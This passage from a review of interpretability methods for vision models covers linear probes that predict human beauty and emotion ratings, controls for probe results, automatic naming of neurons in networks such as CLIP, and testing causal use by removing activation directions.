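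Training made a large difference. For each of the 72 networks, a version with the same architecture but random weights did no better on any rating. The correlation also rose by about 0.42 from the first layer to the last, and the most predictive layers were, on average, 89 to 96 per cent of the way through the network. Later layers can't add information about the picture, so the correlation must rise because they put the existing information into a format that makes the ratings easier to predict.

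To find out which kind of training helps, the team compared 24 networks that shared one architecture and one set of 4.5 million indoor images but had learned different tasks, such as detecting edges or estimating depth. The networks trained to classify objects and scenes gave the best predictions for all four sets of ratings. Human labels are unnecessary, however, because 22 self-supervised networks, which had learned from ImageNet pictures without the labels, did as well as the label-trained ones (average correlations of 0.688 and 0.685). Conwell and colleagues point out that a self-supervised network may still learn to group pictures by category, so their result leaves open whether the probes depend on knowledge of categories.

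CLIP scored highest, with its best image encoder averaging 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the ConvNext. Its lead could have come from learning from captions or from having 400 million pictures to learn from. The SLIP family of networks helps separate these explanations because all its networks were trained on the same images. It comes in three sizes, each with a version that learned from images alone, one that learned from captions and one that learned from both. Learning from captions instead of images alone raised the score by 0.041 in the small size and 0.046 in the large size, with no significant difference in the middle size. The version that learned from both scored highest in every size, and in the large size it scored 0.121 higher than the captions version. OpenAI's large CLIP encoder scored another 0.121 higher than the large SLIP version that learned from both.

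So language probably helps, but a good part of CLIP's lead seems to come from its larger training set. Conwell and colleagues also raise a more awkward possibility. Some captions will have included phrases like "a picture of a beautiful sunset", and to that extent CLIP had already learned from people's opinions before anyone fitted a probe.

### Beauty, or features that predict it

Conwell and colleagues treat the networks as machines that see without feeling. The networks have no bodies and don't deliberate, yet their activations predict much of how people feel. The team concludes that perception may shape feelings more than many psychological theories imply. They describe what the networks have learned as "statistical proxies" of affect.

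That conclusion is about people. The same scores are compatible with at least two accounts of what the networks represent. A network may represent beauty, and the probe may have found the direction along which it does so. Or the network may represent sunsets, lakes, litter and smooth skin, and the probe may have learned from several hundred ratings how much people like each of them. Similarly, an estate agent can predict the price of a house from a spreadsheet that lists floor areas and postcodes but no prices.

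The need to fit the probe to human ratings does not support the second reading, because researchers need labels to find a direction whether or not the network uses it. Fitting a probe for knives also requires labelled photographs, and this does not show that the network has no representation of knives.

Most of the main results fit both readings. Training and depth would improve the probe's predictions if networks gradually built a representation of beauty, but also if they gradually made objects and scenes easier to read and the probe predicted the ratings from those. The similar scores for arousal, valence and beauty fit the second reading slightly better, because a rich description of a scene should support many different ratings about equally well.

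Beauty ratings can also be predicted from a measure that nobody would call a representation of beauty. In *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty*, Dibot, Tieo and colleagues (2023) ran pictures of faces and paintings through VGG16, an older object-recognition network. For each of 15 layers they computed one sparsity value, which is high when a few units carry most of the activation. Together, these values explained between 14 and 28 per cent of the variance in ratings, depending on the set of pictures, even though they don't show which units were active. Dibot and colleagues were testing the theory that people find a thing beautiful when it is easy to process, so sparsity might be close to a cause of beauty. The data only partly support this, because higher sparsity went with higher beauty ratings in some layers and lower ratings in others. Even if sparsity did cause beauty,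 that would not make it a state whose content is that something is beautiful.

The case for the first reading is stronger for CLIP than for the other networks, because training on captions can reward CLIP for distinguishing beautiful pictures from the rest. A self-supervised network gets no such reward unless the distinction helps with its own training task. On theories that tie content to function, this is a reason to attribute a representation of beauty to CLIP before attributing one to a network that never encountered the word.

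When Conwell and colleagues refitted the probes to individual raters, the average correlation for beauty fell to 0.43, and individual correlations ranged from slightly below zero to 0.67. Some of that fall is noise, because each person had rated only about 225 pictures, but people with unusual taste were also harder to predict. So "the network represents beauty" would have to mean something like "the network represents what most of these raters find beautiful".

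### Comparing with an untrained network

A high probe score can come from several sources besides the property itself, and each control addresses some of them. Comparing the network with an untrained network of the same architecture tests whether training contributed to the score. Even a network with random weights computes many different functions of the pixels, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smoothly varying property.

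Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested how much of a probe's success this explains. They generated drawings with four people and two animals at known positions. A linear probe on DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder, explained 88 per cent of the variance in those positions, compared with 33 per cent for a probe on the same architecture with random weights. But both probes used the same fixed penalty, which penalised the random features more heavily because they varied less. When the team used the data to set the penalty, the figure for the untrained network rose to 66 per cent. The trained network still did better, especially on the animals, but a researcher who hadn't tuned the penalty would have greatly overstated the benefit of training. Conwell and colleagues also used a fixed penalty, but they first rescaled every input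 to the same spread, which should remove the simplest form of this problem.

Kutluozen and colleagues then ran the probe backwards, predicting the activations from the positions. If the encoder mainly represented positions, they should account for most of the variation in its activations. They accounted for 18 per cent in the trained network and 2 per cent in the untrained one, so training increased their share but still left most of the variation unexplained. Results were similar for photographs of celebrities with labelled attributes, where DINOv3 and CLIP reached about a third of the highest reverse score that any set of linearly encoded attributes could have reached.

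This doesn't show that the encoder fails to represent positions. A general-purpose encoder needs to represent many other things, and a property that takes up only a small part of the activation space will score low on reverse prediction. But it is a reason not to make the common inference that, because a probe predicts beauty well, beauty is one of the main dimensions along which the network arranges pictures.

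### Random labels

A probe with enough adjustable weights may succeed by memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to read a word's part of speech from its activation. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe could therefore succeed at the control task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

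Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on parts of speech and its accuracy on the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The more complex probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on parts of speech, and it could have got most of that score by memorising.

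Several recent studies of vision models include a random-label control:

- *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) shuffled the training labels in a task with 1,000 categories. Accuracy ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 per cent, where chance is 0.1.
- *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found low accuracy with shuffled labels on the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT, for recognising objects, counting them and locating them.
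- *To See or To Please* (2026) reports that random-label probes stayed at chance in every layer of three vision-language models. On the same activations, a probe could tell whether the model had received the real image or noise with an accuracy of at least 0.99.
- *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used random answer letters to compare two positions inside a vision-language model. Selectivity was above 25 per cent at the position where the model produces its answer and under 10 per cent at the other.

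These checks are useful, but they test for memorising less than they appear to. In Hewitt and Liang's task, words from the training sentences reappear in the test sentences, so a probe can score well by memorising their labels. If each photograph appears only once and has a random label, no probe, however complex, can predict the labels of new photographs better than chance. A result at chance then mainly rules out mistakes in the experiment, such as the same picture appearing in both the training and the test set.

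A closer equivalent for vision would give each category of object a random label. A researcher might label every heron and toaster "threatening" and every bicycle and kettle "harmless", train a probe on these labels, and test it on new photographs of the same categories. If this probe were nearly as accurate as the one trained on real ratings of threat, the original probe might have done little more than memorise which objects are threatening.

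Even then, the control score would depend on both the encoder and the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when random weights replaced a language model's trained ones. An encoder that clearly separates categories such as herons and toasters will make random labels for those categories easy to learn, so its probes will look less selective.

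A probe can look highly selective for a property it doesn't detect if that property often occurs with another. If most threatening men in the photographs hold knives, a probe that detects only knives will do well on the real threat labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inside of AI models, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property, which is too generous in such cases.

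### Object names and matched pictures

A researcher can check for that kind of mistake by fitting the same regression to a list of the objects in each picture instead of the activations, and comparing the scores. If lists such as "man, knife, kitchen" predict ratings of threat as well as the activations do, there is no reason to think the probe detects more than the objects.

*Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) ran a similar test with beauty ratings, using automatically generated captions instead of object names. Captions alone predicted the ratings less accurately than captions and images together, and networks trained only on images accounted for most of the explainable variance. The captions therefore left out something relevant to the ratings, but it may only be ordinary visual detail that short captions omit, such as lighting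 or composition.

Testing within a single category is another partial check. Among the faces in the Vessel set, the predictions of Conwell and colleagues correlated with beauty ratings at 0.884. Category can't explain that correlation, since every image is a face, but age, skin or a smile still could.

Low-level properties are confounds too. *The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World* describes a model, trained on nearly 8,000 photographs, that uses basic elements such as the proportions of a picture's colours to predict whether the picture feels positive. A probe for pleasantness might therefore be detecting colour. The direct remedy is to compare pictures that match in the suspected confound but differ in the property. For threat, we could photograph the same man holding the same knife in the same kitchen, once lunging at somebody and once slicing onions.

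*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) used 4,943 matched pairs of videos to test whether video encoders carry information about physical plausibility. The two videos in a pair look alike, but one shows something possible and the other something impossible, and the probe gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. On V-JEPA, an encoder trained to predict the representations of hidden parts of a video, the best type of probe got 95 per cent of pairs right. The same probe got about 11 per cent when each video was replaced with a single frame repeated for its whole length, and 72 per cent when the frames were in random order. The probe therefore needed much more than static appearance, though it could classify most pairs without the correct order of events.

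Matching is harder for beauty. A sunset is beautiful partly because of its colours, so a photographer can't keep all the colours and shapes the same while changing how beautiful it is. A researcher can at best match one property at a time, for instance by comparing pictures with the same colours but different subjects. That can show that colour alone doesn't explain the score, but it can't rule out every simpler explanation at once.

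### A second set of pictures

A probe may also depend on something peculiar to one collection, such as how its photographers framed landscapes. To test this, Conwell and colleagues fitted probes to the beauty ratings in one set and tested them on the other. Probes fitted to landscapes in OASIS predicted the ratings of Vessel's landscapes with an average correlation of 0.45, and the average in the other direction was 0.47. Within OASIS, the average correlation for landscapes over the three kinds of rating was 0.756. Squaring 0.756 and 0.45 gives about 57 per cent of the variance within the set and 20 per cent across sets. The comparison is rough, because 0.756 isn't for beauty alone, but the loss looks substantial, and the paper seems optimistic in calling the results across sets slightly lower.

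Transfer between different kinds of picture was even weaker. Predictions from probes fitted to Vessel's landscapes had an average correlation of 0.311 with beauty ratings across the OASIS categories. For probes fitted to faces, the average was only 0.055, although faces had been the easiest category to predict within the Vessel set.

This failure to transfer is the best evidence in the study for choosing between the two readings. If the face probe had found a direction for beauty in general, it should have had some success with lakes and animals. It seems to have found features that make faces attractive to people and have little to do with anything else. The landscape result is more mixed, and some features probably matter across several kinds of picture. The failure is also only evidence about the probes that the team fitted. A general direction for beauty could exist alongside features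 specific to faces, and training a probe only on faces would not favor it.

Probes for properties with an objective answer can also transfer imperfectly. Kutluozen and colleagues made their drawings in two styles, with people and animals in the same positions. The predictions of probes on DINOv3 had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true positions when the probes were tested on the style they were trained on, and 0.65 when they were tested on the other style. In the untrained network, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The trained network kept its advantage across styles, which suggests that it encodes position partly independently of style. So a drop between datasets is normal, and we need to compare it with the untrained network's result to judge how bad it is.

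### When a probe finds nothing

A low score is even harder to interpret than a high one. Punzo and colleagues also tried two simpler probes on V-JEPA with the matched videos. A linear probe got only 47.5 per cent of pairs right, where random guessing on each video would get 25 per cent. A small network got 87.7 per cent. The 95 per cent came from an attentive probe, which can compare different moments in a video. Someone who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that V-JEPA encodes little about what is physically possible.

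However, the probes differed in their inputs as well as their complexity. The two simpler probes received one vector per video, averaged over all places and times, and averaging may destroy the information needed to follow an object. The attentive probe received all the vectors. It could also have read the objects' movements from the activations and learned from the labels which movements are impossible. Its success shows that the activations contained the information needed to tell possible from impossible events, but not that V-JEPA had already separated them.

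A linear probe can miss a property that the encoder does represent. A network can store more properties than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions (superposition), but these directions interfere with one another. A network may also encode a property along a curve instead of a straight line. Or the probe may have been trained on too few labelled pictures, with too strong a regularization penalty, or on the wrong layer.

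A probe can predict ratings poorly because people disagree about them. In the Vessel set, art was the hardest category to predict, with an average correlation of 0.451. People also agreed on it least, with one person's ratings typically correlating at only 0.275 with everyone else's. Yet the best CLIP encoder explained 0.92 of the explainable variance for art, while the best ImageNet-trained network explained only 0.62. The uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap, so the difference may not be real. If it is, the ratings contained predictable variation that a probe could not recover from the ImageNet-trained network's activations.

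A negative result is more convincing if the same probe succeeds at something comparable. Suppose a probe can't read threat from a layer but can read knives and frowns from it, using the same photographs and the same number of labels. If the ratings of threat are reliable and more flexible probes fail too, the layer probably has little information about threat in any form that later processing could easily use. If a researcher has tried only a linear probe, the result shows only that this probe, with these labels, could not detect threat.

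## Naming what neurons and directions respond to

With a probe, researchers choose a property and look for it in the activations. They can also start from a unit, find which images activate it, and look for a name that fits those images. This is how units get names like "the happiness neuron". At first, such a name is only a hypothesis about when the unit responds, though it sounds like a statement of what the unit represents.

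Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit as anything that turns an input into a single number, which includes directions, such as d in the toy layer, as well as single neurons. In their view, a good name lets someone predict which images will produce a high number.

### Comparing a unit with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming for convolutional networks, an older design than the Vision Transformer. A unit in such a network applies the same filter all over the image, so it produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, which shows where in the image it responds. The team compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images with labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to particular pixels. The method has five steps:

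1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the area where the unit exceeds the threshold.
4. For every label, compute how far the marked areas overlap with the regions that carry the label.
5. Give the unit the label with the largest overlap, if that overlap is above 0.04.

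The measure of overlap is intersection over union. For unit k and label c,

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where M<sub>k</sub>(x) is the area of image x that the unit marks, L<sub>c</sub>(x) is the area that carries the label, and the bars count pixels. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels in a small set of kitchen photographs:

| Label | Pixels with the label | Pixels also marked by the unit | IoU |
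|---|---|---|---|
| knife | 800 | 300 | 300 ÷ 1,500 = 0.20 |
| hand | 5,000 | 500 | 500 ÷ 5,500 = 0.09 |
| kitchen | 40,000 | 900 | 900 ÷ 40,100 = 0.02 |

The unit is labelled a knife detector. Nine tenths of its marked area lies in kitchens, but "kitchen" scores badly because the unit does not respond to most of the area with that label. The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the marked and labelled areas are the same size, a unit passes when only 8 per cent of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how the networks compare with each other.

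To check the labels, raters looked at the 15 image patches that activated a unit most and judged whether the name described most of them. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names and 91 per cent of names written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 82 per cent of the human names but only 37 per cent of the automatic ones, because Broden has few names for the simple patterns found there.

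Network Dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk", while a person had labelled it "horizontal lines". In photographs of streets, the two labels cover much the same pixels, so a large overlap with the unit's activations doesn't show whether the unit responds to a kind of object or only to stripes. The method's dataset, Broden, also has no labels for emotions or threat, so a unit that responded only to threatening people could at best be labelled a detector of people or hands.

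Bau and colleagues also compared single units with arbitrary directions. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 directions produced by a random rotation of the space. The rotation loses no information, so a linear probe would find the same information before and after it, and the later layers could compute exactly the same outputs if their inputs were rotated back. But the number of different concepts with a match fell by 80 per cent. So in that network, at least, single units lined up with nameable things far more often than arbitrary directions did.

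### Strongest images and synthesised images

A simpler approach, which needs no list of labels, is to sort a large collection of images by how strongly each activates the unit and look at the top few. If they all show knives, the researcher names the unit "knife". But the same images may also all show kitchens, hands and steel, so the unit could be responding to one of those instead.

Feature visualisation tries to get around this by making an image instead of choosing one. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace the method to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan. For a unit with activation h(x), it looks for

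$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h(x)$$

the image x of fixed overall size ρ that activates the unit most. Without a limit such as ρ, the program could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values more extreme. It usually starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. If the synthesised image shows a blade and no kitchen, the blade is probably what matters. Later versions add constraints that make the results look less like noise.

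Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose units produced misleading visualisations, including one of the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on photographs stayed almost the same. Because few researchers will meet a network rigged in this way, the team also tested an ordinary one, Inception-V1, using the units of its last layer, each of which corresponds to a known category.

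If the synthesised image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos and colleagues measured the correlation between the two sets of activations at each layer, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The result was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. So if the synthesised image for a unit shows bared teeth, we can't infer that photographs of people activate the unit because of their teeth.

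They also proved a more general result. If we know only that a unit belongs to a neural network and which images activate it most and least, we have no guarantee of predicting even whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. For example, two units could both respond most to the same picture of a knife, while one responds to nothing else and the other responds nine tenths as strongly to anything made of steel.

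The proof concerns what can be guaranteed for every possible network, so it doesn't show that visualisations of trained networks usually mislead. Its logic also applies to real photographs if a researcher looks only at those that produce the most extreme activations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them, which seems right.

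### Units in CLIP for people and emotions

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) applied both techniques to early CLIP image encoders. Their best-known example is a unit that responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, spiders, and a picture of the written word "spider". For comparison, they describe a unit in Inception-V1 that responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings or text. Of 50 units sampled from CLIP's last convolutional layer, they judged 76 per cent to be interpretable and 18 per cent to respond to several unrelated things. They could not interpret the other 6 per cent.

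Dozens of units seem to correspond to emotions or states of mind. A happiness unit responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". A surprise unit responds to surprised faces, even when they are mostly covered, and to "OMG!". Other units respond to body language or to animals' expressions. Goh and colleagues think these units result from training on captions, since a small change of expression can change what people write about a picture.

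They compare these units to neurons reported in the human brain, including one that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Feucht finds the comparison odd because CLIP is trained to map images to meanings, and neuroscientists dispute the finding about human neurons.

It's harder to say what such a unit represents because it also responds to written words. A mug with "joy" printed on it activates the happiness unit even in an empty room. This activation is an error if the unit represents that someone in the picture is happy, but correct if it represents that the picture has to do with happiness. Goh and colleagues prefer something like the second description and compare the units to topics in a text. They add that the emotion units respond to cues that don't reliably show what anybody in the picture feels. "Happiness neuron" is therefore fine as a label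 for a topic, but it doesn't justify saying that CLIP perceives people as happy.

### What weaker responses showed

Goh and colleagues tested several names over the unit's whole range of activation. They divided the range into equal intervals, from the most negative activation to the most positive, and collected a fixed number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. From this, they estimated the share of images in each category at each level of activation.

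"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" sorts about 650 images by content to study a unit named after Donald Trump. Over 90 per cent of the images that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump. Images of people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, produced weaker activations. Pictures of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags produced negative ones. The first sample contained only four such pictures, so the researchers collected 20 more from an image search without looking at their activations, and found the same effect.

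The images that most strongly activated an East Africa unit showed flags, country names and other national symbols, but at medium strength the unit responded mostly to people's ethnicity. Medium activations are far more common than extreme ones, so on most of the pictures that activate it, the unit responds to how people look. Calling it a detector of national symbols, based only on its strongest images, would miss this. Goh and colleagues suggest that a flag is rare but strong evidence of a region, while people's appearance is common but weak evidence. A unit they named "mental illness" responded most strongly to words such as "depression" and "psychology", and at low to medium strength to ordinary sadness.

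Goh and colleagues point out two limits of this method. The person who sorted the images couldn't see the activations but knew what the team suspected about the unit. The plots also show what activates the unit, but not how often it fails to respond to what it is thought to detect. If half of all happy faces left the happiness unit near zero, they would go unnoticed among the huge number of other images near zero. For the Trump unit, the team partly addressed this second limit by also searching for photographs of particular people and measuring the unit's activation on them.

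Failing to find a unit for some content doesn't show that the network lacks that content. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same work, CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They guessed that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated arrangement.

### From units to text, and back

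Researchers can also use CLIP's text encoder to name image units. Goh and colleagues took prompts such as "i am feeling bored" and worked out which image units contributed most to a match with them. The main contributors for "bored" were a unit for relaxation and one for grumpiness, and the contributors for "powerful" included a unit for lightning. Those for "confident" included a unit that responds to overweight people, and those for "pressured" included one for Asian culture. The team tidied these lists by hand. The lists show what a unit contributes to the output, which can differ from what activates it.

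A later method, the text-based decomposition of Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, applies similar reasoning to CLIP encoders that are Vision Transformers. Each self-attention step in such an encoder consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head adds its result to a running total. Apart from a final rescaling, the image vector z is therefore a sum of contributions, and so is its similarity to the vector t of any text:

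$$t \cdot z = \sum_h t \cdot c_h$$

where c<sub>h</sub> is the contribution of component h. To name a head, the method goes through a pool of written descriptions and picks, one after another, those whose text vectors account for most of the variation in what the head contributes across many images. Some heads get descriptions that are nearly all about colour, others about shape or place.

Suppose the photograph of the man with the knife has a similarity of 0.24 to "a threatening man", and one head contributes 0.15 of that. If that head's descriptions all name tools, the knife probably accounts for most of the match. But the descriptions come from CLIP's text encoder, so they show which texts CLIP represents as similar to the head's output. If CLIP has learned to associate knives with threat, "threat" could appear in that head's list too.

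### Naming units automatically

Goh and colleagues studied a few units by hand, but nobody can do this for thousands. CLIP-Dissect automates the naming, using a list of words and no labelled image regions. It runs a set of images through the network under study and records each unit's activations. CLIP then scores how well each word fits each image. Each unit is named with the word whose scores best match its activations, so the name can change if the list does.

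MILAN describes units in free-form text. It uses a small captioning network, trained on people's descriptions, to produce a phrase for the images that activate a unit most. Describe-and-Dissect does something similar with ready-made models, using one to caption parts of the most activating images and another to summarise the captions.

MAIA goes further by running experiments. A language model guesses what a unit responds to from the images that activate it most strongly, then tests the guess by generating new images or editing existing ones. To test whether a unit detects knives, for example, it can replace a knife in an image with a spoon. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran MAIA on 100 units of one network in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. The run cost about 65 dollars, and MAIA failed to produce a description for about ten of the units at the first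 attempt.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with some category names from ImageNet and measures how strongly the unit responds to images of each. A language model receives the names and their scores and proposes a new name. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the average activation they produce is the name's score. After ten rounds of proposing and scoring, the language model proposes a more general name that summarises the best three, and the method selects the name with the highest score. For one unit, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the method arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the language model had proposed a quarter of the selected names.

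This search can get stuck if none of the starting names is close to what the unit responds to, because the language model then has little information for proposing better ones. *LINE* gives this as the likely reason its method failed on a unit for graduation clothes. The score also favours narrow names, because it rewards whatever activates the unit most. *LINE* treats "hen" as a more precise name than "chicken", but a unit that responded strongly to hens and fairly strongly to all other birds would also get the name "hen".

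Comparing the images that activate a unit most strongly with contrasting images might help in naming it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether a vision-language model names units better when it is also given contrasting images, on ordinary networks, sparse autoencoders and photographs of skin lesions. For a unit thought to detect threats, a useful contrast would be an image of a cook with a knife, if the image leaves the unit inactive.

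### How to score a name

For years, the usual check was to show people the images that activated a unit most strongly and ask whether the name fitted. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show why this isn't enough with an imaginary unit that responds to pets. Given pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit responds to only the first three.

| Name | Share of activating pictures that fit the name | Share of pictures fitting the name that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
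|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a neuron responds to all pets and nothing else. The usual check measures the share of the neuron's responses that a name covers, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". If we instead measure the share of the things a name covers that activate the neuron, "dog" and "cat" score perfectly even though they are too narrow. Intersection over union penalizes names that are too broad or too narrow, so "pet" scores highest.

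The same team turned this into two tests for any scoring method. One randomly removes half the labels from the correct concept, which makes it too narrow, and the other adds labels, which makes it too broad. A sound method should give a lower score in both cases. Of 18 scoring methods, five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score and the area under the precision–recall curve.

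AUC, a popular score, failed. It is the chance that a random picture fitting the name activates the unit more than a random picture that doesn't, with ties counted as half. In a set of 1,000 pictures with 10 dogs and 10 cats, a unit might respond equally to both and to nothing else. For the name "dog", each dog picture activates the unit more than 980 of the 990 non-dog pictures and as much as the 10 cat pictures, so AUC is (980 + 5) ÷ 990, or about 0.995. This score is nearly perfect even though "dog" describes only half of the pictures that activate the unit, which would give it an intersection over union of 0.5.

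This matters for the claims made for LINE, whose average AUC over six networks was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues know about the problem and also report correlations between a unit's activations and another model's scores for how well the name fits each image. LINE had the highest average correlation, but it was only about 0.047, and Describe-and-Dissect was close behind at 0.041. The team says a bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on two of the six networks. On the other four, it averaged slightly higher than LINE (0.058 against 0.056). So the evidence that LINE gives better names than Describe-and-Dissect is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

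Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image-editing model to remove the named object from a picture and leave the rest unchanged. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching unit's activation almost to zero, which is better evidence for the unit's name than a collection of pictures of the object would be. But the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or damaged the image, and then it was unclear whether the name or the editing was at fault.

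In their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods on 100 units from each of two ImageNet-trained networks. Paid raters marked which images showed the named thing, and the team correlated these marks with the units' activations across their whole range. Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, at 0.195, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.160. MAIA and the other two methods scored between 0.120 and 0.125. The methods that use large language models did no better than older and simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because those methods look only at the images that activate a unit most strongly, and so produce names that are too specific. The quality of those methods' names also varied more from unit to unit.

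A correlation of 0.195 means that the name accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in activation. Some of the shortfall comes from the raters, who got about 13 per cent of marks wrong in a pilot test, and some comes from using yes-or-no marks, which can't record how strongly a unit activates. Even so, one short name evidently leaves most of a typical unit's behaviour undescribed.

### Units with several responses

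Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Goh and colleagues mention a unit in Inception-V1 that responds to cars and to cats' heads, and one in CLIP that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Such a unit may pass Network Dissection's cut-off for two labels, but the method reports only the higher-scoring one. LINE's search can follow one response and miss the other.

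Some methods therefore allow compound names. One searches for combinations such as "cat OR dog". Linear Explanations uses weighted sums, such as three parts dog to two parts cat. In automatic scoring by Oikarinen and colleagues, one version of Linear Explanations had a correlation of 0.179 when limited to a single concept and 0.292 when allowed several (about four on average).

Compound names bring back the disjunction problem. "Knife OR frown" may fit a unit's activations better than "threatening person" does, but the better fit doesn't show which of them the unit represents. Goh and colleagues try to distinguish a shared feature from two separate responses by examining synthesised images. The images for the Inception unit showed a whole cat's head as well as the metal and corners of a car, so they concluded that the unit responds to both rather than to a shared feature. That conclusion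 is reasonable, but it relies on the method that Geirhos and colleagues found unreliable.

### When the labeller shares the model's associations

An automatic name also depends on the model that supplies it. Suppose a unit responds to young men in hoods. If the labelling model learned from captions like those used to train the network being studied, it may also associate hoods with menace and label the unit "threatening people". A third model trained on similar data could then confirm the label. OpenAI found associations of this kind in CLIP, including a Middle East unit associated with terrorism.

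Agreement between models has also inflated scores in less sensitive cases. LINE used the same image generator as its AUC benchmark. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its scores on that benchmark fell but stayed higher than those of competing methods. The change made no real difference on the correlation test, which uses no generated images.

The crowdsourced study may contain a similar effect. Linear Explanations got its training labels from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and one way of combining the raters' marks used SigLIP's predictions as a starting point. With that starting point, Linear Explanations led CLIP-Dissect by 0.052 on the Vision Transformer, compared with 0.028 with a neutral one. It came first either way, but the size of its lead depended partly on SigLIP's predictions.

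Human raters only partly solve the problem when a unit's name is evaluative, such as "threat", because a rater who doesn't know the unit's activations can still see a hood as threatening. Pictures that separate hoods from threat, such as hooded men handing out soup and bareheaded people attacking somebody, would test the name better than adding raters.

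## Testing whether the model uses the property

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a Vision Transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a blank grid, which it learned to do without mistakes. In its final layers, a linear probe could read the total with over 90 per cent accuracy from the vector of a single patch containing a shape. But when the researchers replaced such a vector with one from an image with a different total, the network's answer stayed the same, which shows that it wasn't using the total at that position.

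The answer comes from the extra vector that represents the whole image. By the last layers, this vector seems to have stopped receiving information from the patches, so whatever the patches contain at that point can't affect the answer. Information within a single vector can also go unused. If the next layer multiplies the second and third numbers of our toy activation by zero, a probe can still detect the knife from those numbers, but changing them has no effect.

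The opposite mismatch appeared in the middle layers, where probes read the total poorly from the shape patches, yet replacing one of those patches could change the answer. A probe score can therefore mislead in both directions. To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to change the activations, or at least calculate what a change would do.

### Removing a direction

Let v be a unit vector, meaning that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. To remove v from an activation h, compute

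$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

The product h·v is how far h lies along v. Subtracting that much of v leaves a value of zero along v and changes nothing at right angles to it. For the man with the knife, h = (2, 1, 3) and v = (0, 0.6, 0.8):

- h·v = 3.0, as before
- (h·v)v = (0, 1.8, 2.4)
- h′ = (2, −0.8, 0.6)

The rest of the model then runs on h′. If its answer to "Is this man threatening?" moves towards even odds while its answer about his shirt stays the same, that is evidence that the model uses v to judge threat.

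Removing one direction often leaves the property readable. The photograph with the spoon, (2, 1, 0.5), becomes (2, 0.4, −0.3). Both photographs now have a value of zero along v, but a new probe along (0, −0.8, 0.6) gives 1.0 for the knife and −0.5 for the spoon. Concept erasure methods therefore remove enough directions that no linear probe can read the property, though a more complex decoder still might. A simple version trains a new probe after each removal, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats until the probes do no better than guessing.

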